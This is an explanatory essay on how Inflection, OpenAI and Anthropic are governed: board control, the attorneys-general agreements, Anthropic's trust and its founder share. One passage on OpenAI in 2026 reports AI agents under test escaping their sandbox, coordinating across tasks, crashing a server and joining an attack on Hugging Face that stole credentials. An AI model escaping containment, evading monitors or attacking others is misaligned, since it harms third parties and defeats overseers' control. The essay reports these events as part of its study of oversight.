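In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that, by hiring Inflection's team and licensing its technology, Microsoft had acquired at least part of the company's business. That made the deal a merger under British law rather than ordinary recruitment. The authority cleared it because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Its review covered competition, not who would now keep Inflection's safety commitments.

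A more carefully drafted certificate could require a special vote before the company licensed its most advanced models. That would protect the models but not the team, since employees can resign, and California, where Inflection was based, does not enforce most agreements that stop them from joining a competitor.

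## OpenAI: nonprofit control and the agreements with two attorneys general

A company should be more likely to keep to its stated purpose if investors do not choose the directors who interpret it. OpenAI has relied on that idea since 2019, when it put a nonprofit board in charge of the business that raises its money. In 2025 investors received ordinary shares in the business, while the nonprofit kept the right to choose the business's directors. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

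### The capped-profit company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Nonprofits cannot sell shares, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, which it called a capped-profit company. Investors bought a claim on the subsidiary's profits but got no vote on who ran it, because the nonprofit's board controlled it.

OpenAI's first backers could receive up to 100 times what they invested, and any profit above that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which its founders thought might happen if it built artificial general intelligence. The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled them in about four years.

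In the subsidiary's operating agreement, the contract that set out investors' rights, OpenAI warned that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one. The company's duty to the mission came before any duty to generate returns, and OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. On paper, these terms protected the mission more strongly than the rules for a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance its mission with shareholders' financial interests.

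### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: AI policy researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

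Talks about bringing Altman back failed over the weekend, and on Sunday the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

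Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board. The firm concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, had led to the dismissal.

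According to the staff letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The remark hurt the directors badly, but it was a fair reading of what OpenAI had told its investors four years earlier. The legal design held, because investors could not vote the directors out and no court intervened, although Reuters reported that some investors were considering a lawsuit. The directors gave way because they were about to be left with almost no staff.

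Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it made the staff's threat to resign believable. People who resign together usually have to find new work, give up shares and leave behind the models they built. Microsoft offered the staff jobs, ran the data centres OpenAI depended on and already had a licence to the models, so the team could have resumed much of its work under a new employer. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

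OpenAI's employees also had money at stake, since the company was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. The directors weakened their case by never explaining in detail what he had done. Either factor might have defeated them even without Microsoft's involvement, which fits the British regulator's view that Microsoft influenced events but did not drive them.

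The consumer group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit corporation since November 2023 at the latest. Investors still seem to have thought the nonprofit's formal powers mattered, because some of them soon made new funding conditional on a change.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit business, according to Ebrahim (2026), a management scholar at Tufts University. The newsletter Obsolete links the conversion to investors' reported unease about nonprofit control after Altman's dismissal.

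Under the plan OpenAI published that December, a public benefit corporation would run and control the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder that ran charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion.

Investors could not approve this alone, because OpenAI's nonprofit held its assets for the public. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets held in his state, also investigated.

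In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a coalition that included former OpenAI staff urged both attorneys general to stop the plan. The coalition argued that control over how AGI is developed and governed was so important to the nonprofit's mission that giving it up would breach the duty owed to the public. If that is right, a fair price alone would not justify selling control.

OpenAI dropped the plan on 5 May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings credits pressure from the two attorneys general. OpenAI may also have wanted to defend itself against a takeover. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special powers to fend off a bid by Elon Musk. The right to choose directors can protect the people already in charge as well as the mission.

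The coalition was not satisfied with the May version, under which the directors would no longer have had to put the mission first. OpenAI (2025) replied in a 15 May letter to Bonta that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" and that the objectors had the facts wrong.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed its recapitalisation, exchanging old investment claims for new shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The recapitalisation removed the profit caps, as investors had wanted, but did not give them the right to choose the directors.

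The Foundation holds 26% of the company's value, and a separate class of stock gives it power over the board, so Fortune (2026) is mistaken in describing it as having ceded 74% of control. It is hard to judge whether the Foundation got a good price, because it had reportedly owned about 2% plus the right to all profits above the caps, and OpenAI has not published enough about the caps to value that right.

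The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. From the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, a tenfold rise would imply a company worth roughly $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed.

### What the attorneys general required

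Neither official formally approved the deal. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists its main conditions. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, which the California Department of Justice (2025) published in full. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would "not be in court opposing OpenAI's recapitalization plan".

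The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove them. While the Foundation holds these shares, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to amend the mission, sell the company or a material part of its assets, or change the certificate of incorporation in ways that specifically harm the Class N rights.

The Foundation can remove directors on its own, but the certificate also lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share has one vote on this question, these shareholders, who hold 74%, would need about nine-tenths of their shares to back a removal that the Foundation opposed. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

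On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This rule is much stricter than Delaware's ordinary balancing duty, and Not For Private Gain calls it one of the most important concessions. The rule does not cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

OpenAI has not publicly defined what it counts as "safety and security," and its mission is also very broad. Leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity (Lévesque, *Public Good or Private Gain?*, 2026), so a mission to do so rules out little. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that OpenAI has presented broad release as one of the better ways to make AI safe. A director who agreed could vote for an early release without any financial motive.

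The Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over models. OpenAI created it in May 2024 as an advisory body, with Altman among its members (OpenAI, 2024). Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August. In September, Altman left, Kolter became chair, and the board set out the committee's authority in a resolution that OpenAI has not published.

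Under both agreements, this committee belongs to the Foundation, not OpenAI Group. It can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. California's agreement also provides for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's safety and security actions. The committee's chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

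The attorneys general gained a right to advance notice. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change in its mission, a material reduction of the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days start only when the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Delaware has a similar right, but it does not cover headquarters moves. Neither attorney general can veto a change, so one who objects would have to go to court.

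Under the California agreement, members of one of the Foundation's board committees must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior managers of OpenAI Group every quarter. OpenAI must give the office "timely information" about its operations. It must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law would not otherwise require.

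The strength of each term depends partly on which document contains it.

| Term | Where it sits | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints directors | Certificate of incorporation and both agreements | A certificate amendment with the Foundation's approval, after notice to the attorneys general |
| OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation | Certificate and both agreements | As above |
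| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Certificate and both agreements | A certificate amendment, which would break the agreements unless the attorneys general consented |
| The committee can halt a release | Both agreements, an unpublished board resolution and an unpublished contract | The Foundation can narrow the committee's authority, but must notify California in advance of material changes |
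| OpenAI Group follows the principles in the OpenAI Charter | Agreements only | Consent of the attorneys general |
| Meetings, notice periods, annual public report, directors who serve only the Foundation | Agreements only | Consent of the attorneys general |

The agreements therefore include only by reference the OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would have to be in the certificate to legally bind OpenAI Group.

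California's agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general agreed not to object only if OpenAI meets the conditions, and reserved the right to go to court. However, the Foundation keeps control only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give them up.

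### Directors on both boards

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, found that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, so in supervising the company's directors they are mostly supervising themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if they favour the company, their power to hire and fire mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

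Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors who dismissed Altman arguably tried to do so, and three of the four lost their seats within the week. That outcome may support Weissman's conclusion better than the reason he gave.

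The rule on safety decisions applies to directors whichever board they are sitting on, so they should not have competing duties on those issues. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on how the two roles differ. The overlap may also help, since people who help run the company learn about problems sooner than a separate board that depends on managers for information. But outsiders cannot check what a director considered when making a decision. The expense of a delay might be part of why a director sincerely believes it is unnecessary.

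The agreements required the OpenAI Foundation to appoint, within a year, a second director besides Kolter who would serve only the Foundation. It chose Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and advises the US government on frontier models. He joined the Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, and is a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. In his government job, he is to stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

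The other 2026 appointments increased the overlap. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards in July. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

*OpenAI Report Card* describes larger conflicts of interest. About two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares. D'Angelo was among the first members of the Safety and Security Committee. Owning shares in a supplier means a slowdown could cost a director money in a second way, though it does not show that anybody neglected safety. OpenAI Group's board decides which of its members count as independent.

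### The word "safely"

OpenAI's nonprofit used to tell the US tax authorities that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its tax return for 2024, it changed the wording to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ebrahim, who noticed the change, thinks it signals that OpenAI now ranks profits above the safety of its products.

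The edit to the tax return matters less than it sounds, because OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, not its tax return, set the nonprofit's legal purpose. The coalition's open letter quoted that purpose months before the restructuring, and the quoted text did not include the word "safely". The attorneys general then required OpenAI Group to adopt the same mission, which Jennings described as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. *OpenAI Report Card* is therefore misleading when it presents the edit as a change to the nonprofit's mission made during the restructuring.

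Ebrahim still has a point about what OpenAI chooses to emphasise. In the old description, OpenAI also said it did not need to earn a financial return, a line that would have been awkward to keep while preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Before a stock market listing

Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, and Dina says it could debut in 2027. Since California's agreement can end by mutual consent, OpenAI could ask to renegotiate it before the listing. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to drop their AGI clause six months after rewriting it.

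Unlike Microsoft, which had a commercial reason to trade the clause away, Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings earn nothing from OpenAI's sales and have to answer to voters if they give up a safeguard.

The attorneys general have some stake in the outcome, though. The first term in California's agreement concerns where OpenAI keeps its headquarters, and *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay in the state among Bonta's achievements. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. An official who wanted to keep that money in California might concede a safety term to do so.

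A listing could weaken the Foundation without renegotiation. If new shares reduced its stake from 26% to 20%, removing a director it supported would take about 83% of the other shares instead of 90%. This is still a high threshold, and the Foundation would still choose the successor. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive a listing.

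### How the powers worked in 2026

Kolter gave the only public account of the committee at work when he testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that he had met no resistance. His testimony is evidence that the committee acts, but the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long, or whether the requests came before or after the agreements.

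That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way out of their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and agents working on separate tasks began exchanging messages. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests three days later.

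The agents escaped again, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI had not run its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests and took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had announced the breach.

Staff made several decisions in those weeks that plainly concerned safety, and the agreements barred OpenAI Group's directors from considering profit in any of those decisions that reached them. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation. The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped much, because the damage came from models that OpenAI had not released. The committee also oversees safety practices during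 development, but its few part-time directors can act on problems only if someone tells them.

The coalition found no public sign that the Foundation had employed anyone to help with that oversight. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role. Even so, his answer is odd because the nonprofit controls OpenAI Group.

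In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and then held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company attributed the delay to concerns raised by its researchers. The committee may have been involved, but OpenAI did not mention any role for it in its published explanation.

OpenAI had also not published its first annual report on the mission when Not For Private Gain checked its compliance in September, before the first year ended on 28 October. The coalition judged or presumed that most of the other terms were met, often because nothing public suggested otherwise. It could not confirm, for example, that the committee's contractual approval right exists in the form the agreements describe.

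Bonta sued on 16 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the defendants include the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and that the state alleges public nuisance and unfair competition over the Hugging Face attack. California could have brought either claim against a company that had never signed an agreement with it. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published a detailed technical report and strengthened its safeguards.

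The complaint also bears on the right to information. Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, he did not get the facts he wanted about the most serious safety failure since the agreement, despite the promise of timely information and quarterly meetings.

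## Anthropic: a trust, a founders' share and non-voting partners

At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, investors do not choose the people who elect most of the directors. Anthropic was never a charity, so it and its stockholders settled these arrangements themselves, and no attorney general had to accept them. From 2023 its main safeguard was the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In November 2026, just before selling shares to the public, Anthropic also issued a single share that gives its seven founders a majority of the votes on most stockholder matters.

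### The design of the trust

Anthropic first planned a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" and included it in the documents for a 2021 funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so in the meantime Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design, and then replaced the committee with the trust.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the version of the trust that took effect in 2023, which the three had helped to draft as the company's outside lawyers. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, but Anthropic's is a purpose trust, a form allowed by Delaware law in which the trustees serve a stated aim. They must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of people its conduct affects. Trustees who ignored profit would therefore be departing from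 their instructions.

The trust has five voting trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Jason Matheny of RAND; Kanika Bahl of the anti-poverty charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, though it may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

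The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created for the trust. At first it let them elect one of the company's five directors. As time passed or Anthropic raised more money, that number was to rise to two and then, within four years, to three, a majority. Anthropic wanted the trustees to make sure, for instance, that its leaders had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. It did not expect them to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

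Anthropic must also notify the trustees before it takes certain steps. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, based on documents obtained from Delaware in 2024, reports that the trust gets five calendar days' notice before the company sells or transfers stock carrying half or more of the votes. OpenAI's foundation has to give California 21 days' notice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous contributor to the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic must also notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. That requirement might cover a deal like Inflection's licensing of its technology to Microsoft, though the trustees could object only through the directors they had elected.

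A trust without beneficiaries has nobody with a natural reason to sue if the trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's trust agreement lets the company sue to enforce it, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. Such a suit should only make the trustees follow the agreement, so it seems unlikely to let Anthropic or its stockholders subvert the trust, though AI Lab Watch worried that it was a straightforward way to do so. But stockholders are more likely to sue over too much caution than too little, and the lawyers' account does not mention any right for the public to sue.

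### What it took to overrule the trustees

Anthropic did not announce how large a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but the percentages appear in the certificate of incorporation that AI Lab Watch quotes. Stockholders could meet the threshold by winning either separate votes in three groups or a very large majority of all votes combined. The groups included holders of preferred stock, the kind companies usually sell to venture investors.

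| Who had to agree | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes: the founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| and the Series A preferred stock, from the 2021 funding round | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| and all other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Or one vote of all voting shares | At least 75% | At least 85% |

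These figures excluded the trust's own stock. They also excluded non-voting preferred stock, so Amazon and Google had no say by either route.

The higher thresholds would have been hard to reach. In September 2026 each of the seven founders held between 241 million and 246 million shares, according to the Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO*. Five founders would therefore have had about 72% of the founders' stock, just short of the 75% required, so any two could have blocked the separate votes. In a single vote of all shares, holders of a little over 15% could have blocked a change. Until November 2025 the protection was much weaker, because a bare majority of each group was enough.

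Changing the trust provisions in the certificate also required the votes of 75% of the directors. On a board of five, that meant four votes, including at least two from directors chosen by the trust once it had filled three seats. On a full board of seven with four trust directors, it would have meant six votes, including at least three from the trust's directors.

Morley and colleagues wrote that one set of rules governed amendments to the certificate, the trust agreement and the other contracts between the company and the trust. The trustees could also agree on changes with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. This cutoff kept the trustees from rewriting the arrangement with directors they had chosen.

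loops read Anthropic's certificate as amended in September 2026 and found no way in it for stockholders to override the trust. Stockholders could convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent. Delaware's class-vote rule also appears to require the trust's consent to any amendment removing Class T's right to elect directors, because the change would worsen the class's special rights and the trust holds all of its stock. Any override therefore probably worked through the trust agreement, perhaps by changing the trustees or their powers while leaving the trust's stock in place.

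Outsiders could not check this at the time because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for three years. It filed the agreement alongside its prospectus on 26 October 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

### How quickly the trust appointed directors

The trustees were slow to use their right to elect directors. According to AI Lab Watch, they were supposed to choose one in September 2023, but Anthropic announced their first choice, Jay Kreps of the data company Confluent, in May 2024. The trust gained the right to a second seat that July and, in November, to a third, which would have given it a majority.

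Directors chosen by the trust did not hold a majority on Anthropic's board until 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, was appointed, according to Parallax's blog post *the trust*. That was 17 months after the trust gained the right to appoint a majority. The board had seven seats by then, and Palazzolo's *Anthropic Org Chart* (2026) lists a full set of directors in mid-May.

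Kreps resigned later that month, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and by 7 October the trustees had not replaced him. The trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors, and stockholders had chosen the other three. As loops reads the certificate, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust therefore had a working majority for less than two months of the two years before the listing, unless it filled the seat in the last few weeks.

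Matheny left the trust in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and months later the trustees had still not replaced either. By October 2026 Shah was the only one of the first five trustees still serving, and one seat was empty again.

The delays could have innocent explanations. People who know the industry well often have money in it, and Kreps's departure suggests that even a director who starts out suitable can develop a conflict of interest as AI companies expand. But the trust's influence over the company depends on directors, so an empty seat reduces that influence.

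### Five classes of share

Since the listing, Anthropic has had five classes of common stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists on its cover.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Any financial stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | Matters that go to stockholders generally, with one vote a share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
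| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders, holds the only share | The same matters as Class A, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The trust holds the only share | Electing and removing the directors who make up a majority of the board | No |

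The founders' share was added after the first draft of the prospectus, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's commentary on the seven drafts. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that the company was asking its shareholders to approve the plan. At that point the trust had three of the six sitting directors.

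The number of votes the founders' share carries adjusts for each vote so that it always comes to 50.1% of the total, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. If Class A holders have 8 billion votes between them, the founders' share counts for about 8.03 billion. If Anthropic then sells another 2 billion Class A shares, Class A holders will have 10 billion votes and the founders' share will count for about 10.04 billion.

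If every Class A holder voted against the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning that these investors cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote". The founders also owned about 1.7 billion Class A shares in September, which they can vote individually. If there were 8 billion Class A shares in total, the founders' shares would add almost 11 percentage points to their vote, for a combined 61%.

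Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, however much stock he or she owns, so any four of the seven can normally direct the share, though some decisions need more than four votes. The members are Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member.

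All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a founder who gave away as much as 98% would still have a say over the founders' share. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities that own Anthropic stock, under proxies that the charities cannot revoke.

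### Deadlock and the end of founder control

Seven people can tie on a yes-or-no question only if someone leaves or abstains. If they tie, the founders' share generally follows the split among Class A votes, subject to a quorum (a minimum turnout).

For example, if six founders split three against three and Class A holders voted 60% in favour of a proposal, the founders' share would add 30.06 percentage points in favour and 20.04 against. The result would be 60% to 40%, the same as without the founders' share. Ordinary stockholders therefore decide the vote when the founders are divided, although the founders' own Class A shares would still count.

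The founders' share has no expiry date. If Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, the share begins to lapse, and Anthropic takes it back without payment 450 days later. The share could therefore last about a year and a half after the fifth founder leaves. The founders could end it sooner by dissolving Founder LLC.

Once the founders' share is gone, Class A holders will decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. They will not be able to replace those directors all at once because the board will then divide into three groups, each serving a three-year term, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The trust's right to elect a majority of the board does not depend on that share and has no expiry date.

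### Who fills each board seat

Before the listing, the trust could choose four of the seven directors. In October 2026, Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former White House official Chris Liddell held three of those seats, and Kreps's was still vacant. Common stockholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Holders of voting preferred stock elected the seventh, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Anthropic had created that seat in 2023 so that investors would always have a representative on the board.

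The trust still elects a majority of the board. Holders of Class A stock and the founders' share vote together on the remaining directors, so any four founders can decide those elections. Outside investors no longer have a class vote that guarantees them a director.

Anthropic is now a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement that only independent directors sit on the board's nominating committee. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust chose.

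The trustees do not manage the company and cannot dismiss its chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To remove Dario Amodei, they would have to persuade their appointed directors to dismiss him, or replace those directors with others who would.

### Who can overrule the trustees now

Under the old thresholds, any override of the trust needed support from outside investors. Even if all the founders agreed, they also needed the Series A investors and later investors with votes, or 85% of all votes. In June 2026, before the founders' share became public, Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) could still present investors as the main threat to the trust.

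Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, employees have replaced investors in that role. Class E stock has no financial value and carries votes only on limited matters, which makes sense if it is mainly used for such decisions.

That should reassure anyone worried about pressure from Anthropic's funders, because neither a venture fund nor a cloud provider could remove the trust by itself or demand its removal in exchange for a vote. It is much less reassuring for anyone worried about Anthropic's own management, because the founders run the company that pays the employees, and many employees own stock that could lose value if the trustees delayed a model.

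Some employees would probably still resist a plan to weaken the trust, because Anthropic attracts people who care about AI safety. But those who object most strongly may leave, and Rijo reports that employees forfeit their Class E stock if they join a competitor. A researcher who moved to another frontier developer after a dispute over safety would therefore lose their vote.

OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their way against the board in 2023. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's employees and founders could instead vote to overrule a decision by the trustees.

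The rules for changing Anthropic's public purpose may be different. By default, Delaware law requires a board resolution and then approval by a simple majority of the voting stock, and the founders' share alone is a majority. Unless Anthropic's certificate sets a stricter requirement, the directors elected by the trust would be the only check on the founders changing the purpose. The company has also prepared for the possibility of losing the trust. According to KSL, even if Class T stock passed to someone with no duty to the mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. According to the prospectus, such provisions are meant to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

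### Amazon and Google without votes

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Rijo reports that Amazon's agreement caps its stake at 12%, so the cap may be calculated from a total that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Each company owns more than all the buyers in the public offering combined, who bought 1.127 billion shares, or about 9% of Anthropic. That figure includes shares sold by the founders and the extra shares the banks had an option to buy.

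All of Amazon's and Google's stock is non-voting Class N, so they cannot elect a director, join dissatisfied investors in removing one, or vote to sell Anthropic to themselves. If their stock carried votes and Anthropic had kept its 85% rule, they could have used their combined 28.4% to block any change to the trust, including one that strengthened it.

A takeover would also be difficult for the partners in other ways. Under Delaware's usual rules, a merger needs the approval of the board and of a majority of the voting stock. Amazon would therefore have to win over a board on which the trust elects the majority, and then at least four of the founders. It could not outvote the founders, though they could still decide to sell. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, had only their own bargaining position when they sold to Google, and their conditions did not last.

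Class N stock turns into Class A if its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon could create up to 1.9 billion new votes by selling its whole stake, but the buyers would hold them, and the founders' share would grow to match. The buyers' votes would matter more once the founders' share lapsed.

Share classes do not limit what a partner can ask for in a contract. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo, and the filed version of the agreement leaves out the targets. Investors can see that Google has no votes, but not how quickly Anthropic must grow to get the money. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* raised the question in 2024 of whether the company's structure could withstand pressure from Amazon and Google, and the share classes settle this only for pressure exerted through votes.

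### Founder control

Critics object first that the new structure depends on too few people. Four founders can decide almost any stockholder vote, as long as three of the seven founders stay involved. Large investors have long opposed such arrangements, partly because stockholders lose their main way of correcting managers who make mistakes.

That can matter for safety as well as profit. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, another Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times, notes that Meta, which its founder Mark Zuckerberg controls, spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. A founders' majority at Anthropic could block stockholders whether they wanted more caution or less.

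Anthropic says its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed at the company they founded. Their shared control depends less on one person's judgement than Elon Musk's control of SpaceX does. The founders' share pays no dividends, so nobody can get richer by owning it. The company warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term.

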